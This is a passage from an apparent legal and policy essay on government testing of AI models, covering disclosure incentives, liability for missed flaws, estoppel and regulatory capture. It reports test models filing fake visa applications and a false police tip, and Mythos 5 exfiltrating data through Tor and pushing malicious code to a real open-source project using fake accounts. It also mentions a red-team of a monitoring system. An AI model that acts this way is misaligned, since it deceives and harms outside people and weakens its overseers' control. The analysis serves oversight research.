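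All of this works only if the enforcer can find violations by itself. An inspector can sample a factory's waste water without the factory's cooperation, but outsiders have little chance of finding a flaw in an unreleased AI model on their own. Discovery is much more likely after launch, when millions of people can attack the model, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. The pollution evidence therefore applies better to flaws in released models than to pre-deployment testing, where the government needs candour most.

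### Testers without power can lose access

If enforcement power were the main obstacle to candour, developers would be most open with testers who have none. Some evidence supports this. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. This was the first time a leading AI developer had given outside evaluators such access to its internal systems, according to Charnock and colleagues. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

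METR can't fine anyone, which presumably made Anthropic more willing to invite it. But Anthropic chose to host the assessment, which covered only a subset of its monitoring systems and used a single evaluator. A developer that feared the result could have offered less access or none. UK AISI can't punish developers either, yet Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute first, reportedly because of a request from Washington.

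Access may become harder to get as models become more valuable. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers expected voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient "as the costs of providing transparency increase". They advised the government to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case voluntary arrangements failed. In the formula, a month's delay costs more when a model earns more, so a promise that once made disclosure worthwhile may no longer be enough.

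A second weakness of relying on testers without enforcement powers is that even if they are independent of the government's enforcers, those enforcers may still be able to demand their findings. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may worry that an outside evaluator will uncover something that creates legal risk. They suggest agreeing in advance on how to publish findings and on what the evaluator will do if the law compels it to disclose them. Such an agreement can make the risk more predictable, but a private contract can't override a subpoena.

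### Anthropic reports its own incidents

In October 2026, officials had a chance to show how they would treat a developer that disclosed a problem. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the public form on the department's website, 19 of them in August. The department had processed none, and the model had not broken into any of its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company had discovered the incidents in late September.

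The next day, Anthropic gave details to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, and published its own report. The task force's leaders responded by condemning the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told every AI company to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, and said this was "not optional", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

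Anthropic got a public reprimand for its disclosure, but no announced fine or restriction. Whether that would discourage the next company from disclosing depends on what that company would expect to happen if it stayed silent. Silence was risky in this case because the State Department already had the visa applications and the Philadelphia police already had the tip, and somebody could well have traced them to Anthropic. The episode therefore fits the formula, but it doesn't show what a developer would do about a flaw that only its own engineers could see.

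The task force's instruction is also weaker than it sounds. Its leaders did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report, or offer any protection to one that did. They told companies to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". A developer's lawyer would read that as a sign that a report might start a case.

Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, will build a more permanent system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This could cover the jailbreak that the engineer finds in the earlier example. Michael leads the task force with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The White House has therefore put the head of an enforcement agency among the leaders of the body that receives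 the reports, whereas the FAA sent pilots' reports to NASA to keep them away from enforcers.

### What the Federal Trade Commission has demanded

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC opened an investigation into the two companies in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's disclosures in October therefore can't have started it. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that when the investigation became public at the end of September, AI companies were under scrutiny for security incidents they had not previously disclosed.

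On 14 October, five days after the task force's statement, the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. According to a person familiar with the investigation, the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

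On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

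If a company claimed in its marketing materials that its safeguards were strong, while test results in its safety records showed they were weak, the agency could argue that the company had deceived its customers. The test results would be the best evidence. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek a 20-year order and large penalties if the company breaks it.

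There is no public evidence that the FTC has received material from government testing. Neither the FTC nor the companies have said that the agency received results from CAISI or UK AISI, and press reports about the demands don't mention it. The investigation is therefore evidence that a developer's safety records can attract an enforcer's attention, but not that the developer's cooperation with testers has been used against it.

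The agency may not need the testers to pass anything on, because developers keep the reports of weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI send them. A broad demand for documents about safeguards could well cover those reports and engineers' emails about them. The confidentiality terms in a testing agreement would probably not let a company refuse, and a use restriction that bound only the testers would not help either. The workplace and cyber rules go further because they give some protection to the company's own copy of the report.

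A developer that expects such a demand has a reason to ask testers to report by phone instead of in writing. The FTC plans to send demands to "third party AI organizations", according to Curi's source, who did not say which ones. If these include outside evaluators such as METR, the FTC could read their notes on a model without asking its developer for anything, so the developer may also have to consider what those notes contain.

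## Who is liable when a government test misses a flaw?

A developer can't disclose a jailbreak that neither its own engineers nor the government's testers have found. In the earlier example, a criminal gang discovers one a few months after launch and uses it to shut down a hospital. Suppose the shutdown injures some patients by stopping their treatment. The gang is the obvious defendant, but the police may never find it, so the patients' lawyers will consider suing the government that tested the model and the company that built it.

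No court appears to have decided who is liable when a government test misses a flaw in an AI model. The best guides are older lawsuits over aircraft, vaccines, ships and breast implants, in which an inspector approved a product that later injured people or a ship that later sank. In those cases, government inspectors seldom had to pay damages, and manufacturers could only sometimes use the inspectors' approval as a defence.

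### Suing the American government

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, a rule known as sovereign immunity. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the government over an official's negligence roughly as they could sue a private person. But the Act kept immunity for any "discretionary function", even when an official abuses that discretion.

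The U.S. Supreme Court applied this exception to safety inspectors in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). In 1973, a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and the victims' families argued that the government had been negligent in certifying the aircraft type in 1958, because the bin under the sink did not meet the safety rules' requirement that it be able to contain a fire. The justices decided the case together with one about an air taxi that crashed after a fire linked to its gasoline-burning cabin heater.

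The justices unanimously sided with the government. Manufacturers had to inspect and test the aircraft themselves, while the FAA, with fewer than 400 engineers, spot-checked their work. Officials were weighing safety against limited staff when they decided how much to check and which manufacturers to trust, and the justices did not want judges to second-guess that choice in a damages suit. Rice (1985), in *United States v. Varig*, objected that the opinion treated two very different cases alike and confused the law on negligent inspection. The criticism has some merit, because deciding not to inspect a part is different from inspecting it and missing the fault.

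Four years later, the justices set a limit. In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving safety data that the law required, and had released a batch that failed the safety standards.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court let the family's suit continue and set out a two-step test. A judge first checks whether a statute, regulation or policy told the official exactly what to do. If it did, the official had no choice to make, and the government is not immune if the official disobeyed. If the official did have a choice, the government is immune only if it was the kind of choice that rests on public policy. The claim about the batch depended on the allegation that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had adopted a policy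 of testing every batch and blocking any that failed. An agency can therefore lose its immunity by writing a strict rule and then ignoring it. LSU Law's *Ministerial Tasks* gives the example of a health department checklist.

The limit has cost the government money. In 1993, a federal appeals court upheld its liability to other people who had caught polio, because regulators had approved vaccine that did not meet a written standard. But the Supreme Court had already made such suits harder again in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a case about federal supervision of a failing savings bank. If the rules leave an official a choice, judges now presume that the choice rests on policy, even if the official never considered policy.

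CAISI's tests look much more like the spot checks in *Varig* than the vaccine licence in *Berkovitz*. No statute appears to tell its staff which attacks to try on a model, how long to keep trying or what counts as a pass. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told officials that they "shall" develop a classified benchmarking process, but left its design to them. The patients' lawyer would argue that competent testers would have tried splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. The government would reply that *Varig* protects the choice of which attacks to try in a few weeks.

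This would change if testers had to follow specific steps. Suppose the government's unpublished framework requires them to try 200 known jailbreak methods on every covered model, and they stop at 150 because the launch date has arrived. They could not easily defend skipping the other 50 as a policy choice. If they tried all 200 but misread the results, the outcome would be harder to predict, because a judge would have to decide whether interpreting the results involved any policy judgment. The patients would also need to know what the framework requires, and the government has refused to release it.

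Even without immunity, the patients would have to show that a private tester would owe them compensation under state law. Many states follow a "Good Samaritan" rule, which requires anyone who volunteers to protect others to do it carefully. The rule usually applies only if the careless work increased the danger, took over a duty that someone else owed the victims, or led someone to rely on it. Most patients will never have heard of CAISI, so they probably couldn't claim that they relied on its testing themselves. They would have a better argument if the developer had cancelled its own last round of attacks because government testers were doing the same work.

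Relying on the test can also weaken a claim against the government. Congress kept the government immune from claims of misrepresentation, including careless misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple overpaid for a house after a federal appraiser failed to notice serious defects. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because their loss came from relying on the appraisal. A hospital that bought an AI system because CAISI had found nothing wrong with it, and then lost money, would have much the same problem.

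### Inspectors in Britain

The British government gave up most of its immunity from negligence claims in 1947. A victim still has to show that the inspector owed them a duty of care, which courts have found in some cases and rejected in others.

In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a ship carrying lead and zinc developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from a classification society, a body that inspects ships, called for permanent repairs but let the ship sail with temporary ones after the shipowner objected. It sank within days. The cargo was worth about $6 million, and its owners sued the society for the losses they could not recover from the shipowner.

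The House of Lords, then the highest British court, held by four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who could insure against it. The judges also gave weight to the society's public purpose as a non-profit body working for safety at sea.

Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal decided in favour of a passenger injured in a light aircraft. The owner had built it from a kit and fitted a gearbox that did not match the propeller, but an inspector had certified it as fit to fly. The judges held that the inspector and his association owed the passenger a duty of care. The passenger had suffered a physical injury, and the owner could not lawfully have flown the aircraft without approval.

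The injured patients resemble the passenger in *Perrett* more than the cargo owners in *Marc Rich*. But a developer doesn't need UK AISI's approval to launch a model, and the institute has expressly refused to call any system safe. British judges are also reluctant to make public bodies pay for failing to prevent harm caused by others. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), officers attended an accident on an icy road, put up a warning sign, and then took it away and left. Another driver skidded on the ice and killed a man. The Supreme Court rejected his widow's claim because the police had not made the road more dangerous than they found it.

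UK AISI is therefore unlikely to owe the patients anything for a missed jailbreak, unless its work made matters worse. If Parliament gave it the power to block launches, its findings would matter more, but it would also be easier to sue because its position would be closer to that of the aircraft inspector.

### Breast implants and the EU

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them around the world. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, a notified body like those that now assess some high-risk AI systems, had approved the company's quality system. Its inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never ordered an examination of the implants.

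The manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued the assessor. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or inspect the manufacturer's records, but that it had to take all the steps needed to do its job if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but reopened the question in another implant case in 2020. French courts disagreed with one another for years, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

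So a private assessor in the EU can be liable for a missed fault, depending on the country and on what the assessor had noticed. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless a member state takes on the liability. The *Schmitt* rule sensibly expects assessors to follow up warning signs they see, but it also makes them safer from lawsuits if they avoid seeing any.

A victim who wanted to sue over the AI Office's own tests would have to claim against the EU. The EU pays damages only for a "sufficiently serious" breach of a rule meant to protect individuals. The AI Office has wide discretion over which models to evaluate, so a victim would struggle to show such a breach.

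Developers face the same obstacle if the Commission restricts a model by mistake. In 2001 the Commission unlawfully blocked the electrical company Schneider's takeover of a competitor, Legrand. Schneider asked for about €1.7 billion, but in 2009 the Court of Justice limited its compensation to the cost of going through a repeated review.

### Can the developer point to the test?

If the government can't easily be sued, the developer becomes the main defendant, and it will want the jury to hear that government experts found nothing wrong. In the United States, this evidence helps the developer most when Congress has required government approval before the product can be sold.

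*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to open a patient's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter after its most demanding review, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. Congress had barred states from adding their own safety requirements for such devices. The Supreme Court held eight to one that damages under state law would amount to an added requirement, so the patient lost.

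This legal protection depends on how thorough the review was. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the same court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that had gone through a quicker review. The FDA had mainly checked whether the part was equivalent to one already on sale, and such reviews took about 20 hours on average.

The law treats drugs differently. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with a nausea drug and some of it entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but did not rule out the method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld her award against the manufacturer, Wyeth, by six to three. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA, and Congress had never barred such claims over drugs.

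A developer that has volunteered for an AI test is in a weaker position than the manufacturer in *Wyeth*, which had an official approval. CAISI doesn't approve models, and nothing in Executive Order 14409 displaces state law. Developers welcomed Trump's disclaimer of any licensing or preclearance requirement as protection from regulation, but it also deprives them of a defence, because without a federal requirement they can hardly claim that federal law stopped them from making a model safer. Lutnick's statement that his department had worked to "approve" Fable 5 is unlikely to help Anthropic, since export controls govern whether foreigners may use a model, not whether it is safe enough for an American hospital.

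The test is still some evidence that the developer took care. A jury deciding whether the developer was negligent will consider its precautions, and inviting outside experts to attack a model is a good one. The weight of this evidence depends on how much time and access the testers had. A jury would give more weight to three weeks with a nearly finished model and its safeguards switched off than to a few days with the public version.

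The same evidence can also help the patients. If the testers reported a related weakness and the developer launched anyway, the report shows that the developer knew of the danger. Even if the report was clean, the developer will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a gang's attack on a hospital, because it handed over the model precisely so that officials could check whether criminals might use it for hacking.

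The developer may not be able to use the evidence. CAISI runs some of its tests in classified settings, and federal rules often let agencies refuse to send employees to testify in private lawsuits. The developer might be able to show only that a test took place, by citing a press release.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Evidence of care matters less when the law makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product whether or not the company was careless. The EU has had such a law since 1985, and its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI. The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless a company later modifies them substantially.

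The directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. If another firm builds the system on a developer's model, the model is a component, and the developer can be liable too. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The injured patients could claim under the directive, but the hospital could not, because only natural persons can claim. The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that isn't purely for professional use. The patients could claim full compensation from the developer even though the gang also caused the harm, because a third party's actions don't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes.

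The developer could defend itself by proving that, given the state of scientific knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect when the developer released the model or while the model was still under its control. A government test that found nothing would support this claim but not prove it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what one team found in three weeks, so an obscure paper describing the same jailbreak could defeat the defence. Member states may also choose not to allow this defence.

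A developer can also avoid liability if the law required the feature that made the product defective. This would seldom apply to AI, because testers don't order developers to leave models vulnerable to jailbreaks.

The directive also requires judges to consider any recall or similar safety intervention by an authority when they decide whether a product was defective. The intervention doesn't create a presumption of defectiveness, but it will be hard for a court to ignore. A recall by the AI Office could therefore help people win compensation from the developer and cost it far more than its lost sales, which gives the developer more reason to fight a recall.

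Victims can also ask a court to order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The developer may therefore have to hand over the record of its dealings with the testers, although the court must protect trade secrets. The directive does not make the testers liable, because it applies to manufacturers, importers, sellers and similar businesses.

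### Does a clean result bind the government?

Suppose the testers find nothing wrong with a model, and a year later the FTC or BIS takes action against the developer over the same model. The developer might feel that the government has contradicted itself. In private disputes, a rule called estoppel can prevent a person from contradicting a statement they led someone else to rely on. American courts almost never apply estoppel to the federal government.

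The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). A government agency insured an Idaho farmer's wheat after local officials assured him that all of it qualified. Drought destroyed the crop. The Supreme Court held that the agency didn't have to pay because a federal regulation excluded most of the wheat, even though neither the farmer nor the officials knew that.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability benefits because he had followed out-of-date advice from a Navy employee. The Supreme Court rejected his claim and noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government it had reviewed. The Court has never ruled out estoppel against the government completely, but lower courts generally require serious misconduct by an official, not just a careless mistake.

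The rule seems harsh on the farmer, but without it any official could change what Congress had enacted by giving bad advice. It is also hard to avoid in the AI case, because CAISI has no authority to approve a model and so can't bind an agency that has authority over it. Any approval that testers gave Fable 5 before its launch would not have bound the Commerce Department.

A developer would have a better argument against criminal charges. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), prosecutors charged a company with discharging waste into a river. The Supreme Court held that the company should have been allowed to show that the government's regulations had misled it into thinking the discharge was legal. But once a developer receives a letter ordering it to stop, it can no longer claim that an earlier test misled it.

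A signed contract would also be a stronger basis for liability than a test result. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the government had promised favourable accounting rules to firms that took over failing savings banks, and Congress then changed the rules. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. But an official with the right authority has to make the promise. The 2024 testing agreements probably wouldn't count as contracts because they are memoranda of understanding.

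A clean result can help the developer defend itself even if it binds nobody. If the FTC accused a company of lying about its safeguards, favourable results from government testers would be good evidence that the company believed its claims. They would be less useful against BIS, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual law that lets judges overturn arbitrary agency action.

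### When the test itself does harm

Testers can also do damage themselves. UK AISI was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks when, on 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, which disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, found that in 10 of 122 runs a model had acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

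In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the models' unsanctioned activity, but that activity had begun three days earlier.

UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so nobody has much to claim for. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged other people's computers, the owners would have had a stronger case than the hospital's patients, because UK AISI would have caused the damage with an agent it was running rather than failed to prevent somebody else's attack. American owners suing at home would first have had to overcome the British government's immunity as a foreign state. That immunity has an exception for harm done in the United States, but the exception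 doesn't cover discretionary decisions.

If CAISI had run such a test, American courts would have to distinguish its policy choices from its mistakes. In *Berkovitz*, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed an earlier case in which deciding to operate a lighthouse was a policy choice, but letting it fall into disrepair was negligence. By the same reasoning, the government might be immune for deciding to give models internet access, because that decision involves weighing realistic testing against risk. It would have more trouble defending a mistake in the instructions it gave the model.

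UK AISI deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards, and it accepted that this setup enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It also admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. In some runs, its own faulty prompt led the model to treat going beyond the permitted scope as the only way to solve the task. But the institute said this did not fully explain the behaviour, because a model sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

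Anthropic accepted part of the blame. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three others from outside tests to a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and they explained away evidence that their targets were real. In October the company called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). It also argued that the faulty instructions had made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules.

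Both organisations replayed the incident in simulations, which give some idea of how a court might divide the blame. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that it might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%. At UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its own work just before it submitted the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They tried 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider, and the model still attacked every time. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 attempts.

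A clear limit would therefore probably have prevented the attack. Somebody suing UK AISI could argue that a careful tester would have set one. UK AISI could reply that it should not need to tell a safety-trained model not to attack strangers. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would hurt a real person. Most of the other models they tested did the same, so testers can't rely on a model's answers to judge whether a test is safe to run.

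Neither organisation appears to have said who would have paid if the attack had succeeded. The testing agreement may settle this, but its terms aren't public. The question is more pressing for a private tester, which has no state immunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into real outside systems. All four happened in tests built by one evaluation partner, and in each a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Charnock and colleagues list legal protections among the terms that outside evaluators and developers should agree in advance.

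Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access. Testers should confirm beforehand that the model can solve the task, tell it what is off limits, and monitor it continuously so they can stop the test. These precautions are sensible, but a tester that commits to them and then skips one gives any future victim a written standard to use against it. In an American case, the *Berkovitz* rule would probably apply only if the agency had adopted the practices as its own binding policy.

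### What the fear of blame does to testers

A government tester has more reason to fear blame than damages. After a disaster, a legislature can cut the tester's budget and a minister can replace its leaders. The victims of a missed flaw are easy to identify, while most people who would have benefited from an earlier launch don't know it. The tester therefore has more to lose by passing a dangerous model than by delaying a safe one.

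A tester worried about liability can reduce its exposure by testing fewer things. In *Marc Rich*, Lord Steyn warned that classification societies facing liability might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it. An AI tester might similarly leave a difficult subject, such as attacks that unfold over several weeks, to others. UK AISI faced a similar trade-off after the July incident. Its staff must now justify giving a model internet access in a cyber test, a rule that protects outsiders but can make the test less like a real attack. AISI (2026) insists that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, which seems right.

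A tester that can delay a launch can also protect itself by asking for more time. CAISI can do little of this under a voluntary scheme with a 30-day limit, but an agency with the power to block a model could wait until it felt safe. It might still miss the flaw, but it could show that it had been careful.

A government agency that tests models also has reasons to say little about its tests. If it published a finding that a model passed, the developer would use the finding in advertising, and lawyers would cite it in lawsuits after an accident. American law also gives an agency a reason to keep its procedures vague, because it faces more legal risk if they say what testers "must" do than if they say what testers "should" do. This is unfortunate, because developers and the public can't judge how much a clean result is worth unless they know what the test covered.

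Immunity from lawsuits gives testers less reason to be careful and may leave their victims without compensation. UK AISI's conduct in July suggests that fear of blame doesn't always stop an agency from being open about its errors. It published an account of its own mistakes within a week and arranged for METR to review the incident independently. But it had found no serious harm, and its own security staff had discovered the problem. An agency might be less open if patients had died and it had to face their families.

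An agency that both tests and enforces can also protect itself by punishing the developer. Suppose the EU's AI Office evaluates a model, misses the jailbreak and then learns about the hospital from the news. It could seek a fine on the grounds that the developer should have found and fixed the flaw. That might well be true, but the officials would have missed the same flaw, and a large fine would draw public attention to the developer's failure instead of theirs.

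## Can the testers be captured by developers, or by the government itself?

Officials may soften or exaggerate a test result because they fear blame, but also because someone pressures them. In the earlier example, the testers must record how serious the jailbreak they found is, while the developer and perhaps a minister hope for a particular answer. Critics have accused AI developers of trying to capture their overseers, and the Trump administration of making CAISI serve its own purposes, though both accusations are hard to prove.

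### What would count as proof

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire their regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. A regulator can give firms things they can't easily get in a market, above all protection from new competitors. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an American airline and had not let a new long-distance carrier start since 1938.

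Firms tend to win contests over regulation because each has more at stake than any member of the public. Suppose a rule earns five firms $20 million each and costs 200 million customers a dollar each. The rule costs customers twice what it earns the firms, but the firms can afford lobbyists, and a customer has little reason to fight over a dollar. AI testing has a similar imbalance, since a few developers have billions of dollars at stake in their next launch, while most voters have probably never heard of CAISI.

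Almost any rule helps some firm, so a determined critic can use Stigler's theory to find capture everywhere. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Somebody alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, clearly enough that others could dispute it, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this and did something effective enough to have plausibly caused much of the change. This standard does not count it as capture when an official helps a company by mistake or out of honest conviction.

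Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulator or a new one. Under weak capture, the regulator still does some good, but less than it should.

Their definition covers only industry. A critic can use the same three steps to judge political leaders, but elected leaders are supposed to direct government agencies, so an instruction from the White House is not suspicious in itself. The critic has to show that leaders turned the testing towards a private or partisan purpose.

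### How a developer could steer its testers

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that an outside checker should be neither paid by the organisation it checks nor answerable to it, even when it works inside that organisation's building. CAISI and UK AISI both pass this test of independence, since governments fund them. But they still need each developer's consent to see an unreleased model, and a developer may refuse to share its next model with a tester that has embarrassed it.

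There is no public evidence that UK AISI or CAISI has softened a finding to keep its access. UK AISI's record suggests the opposite. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The developers decided what to list, so the documentation is little help in judging any findings they left out. The lack of CAISI findings also doesn't show that CAISI was soft on the developers, because it is smaller than UK AISI and may have reported its findings privately.

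A lack of money can also make testers dependent on developers. CAISI has about $15 million this year, including part of a government loan, and less than a third of UK AISI's staff. Anthropic has promised government testers help from its engineers and a share of its computing power, which a centre with so little money would find hard to refuse. The agencies working on the classified tests may be short of experts too. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff at the federal cybersecurity agency, one of three responsible for those tests, and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

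Engineers on loan from a developer could influence a tester without anyone intending it. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the views of people they like, admire or resemble. The risk is plausible in AI because testers and developers' staff often went to the same universities and read the same papers. This kind of capture is hard to show under Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence of intent, because there may have been none.

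People also move between government testing bodies and developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Evidence from other agencies is mixed on whether the prospect of such a move makes officials more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents, and lower-quality ones, to firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later left for private practice had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show off their skills. An AI tester who wants a job at a developer might go easy on its models, or might test them harder, since breaking a well-known model's safeguards is a good way to impress an employer.

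Developers could also try to shape the thresholds that their rivals must meet, as Stigler's theory predicts. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had supported California's new law on frontier AI, but that law puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic. Most start-ups earn less than that, so the law is a poor way to keep out small competitors.

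The federal framework gives more reason to suspect capture. Large developers know what is in it, while smaller ones and the public do not. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, complained that outsiders have "no visibility" into which firms or organisations are shaping it. Outsiders also can't judge the benchmarks that developers have to meet. These are good reasons to publish the framework, but they show only that developers had a chance to shape the threshold, not that any of them did.

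*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best-known research on capture in American AI policy, draws on interviews with 17 experts. Fifteen said that industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. They were giving opinions about AI policy in general, when the US government's testing agreements were new or did not yet exist, so the interviews are more useful as a list of risks than as evidence about testers.

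In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. That shows intent and action, two things Carpenter and Moss ask for, but it doesn't show any effect on testing. OpenAI also called for a stronger CAISI in early June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The company may have wanted a friendly federal tester as an alternative to stricter state laws, but a developer trying to weaken its examiner would not usually ask Congress to give that examiner more money.

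### How Boeing certified its own aeroplane

The Boeing 737 MAX is a much better documented case of a company steering a safety agency. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check a new airliner by itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees confirmed that designs met the FAA's rules, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the transportation department's inspector general.

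Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Its engineers added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically by tilting part of the tail. At first, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could tilt the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees, based on a single sensor's reading.

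Boeing told some of the FAA's certification engineers about this change, but not the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft had asked that group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed because it believed pilots would almost never encounter the system. The chief technical pilot learned about the more powerful version later that year and did not correct the group's mistake. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

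A House committee later found that four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about a 2012 simulator session and did not tell the agency. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic.

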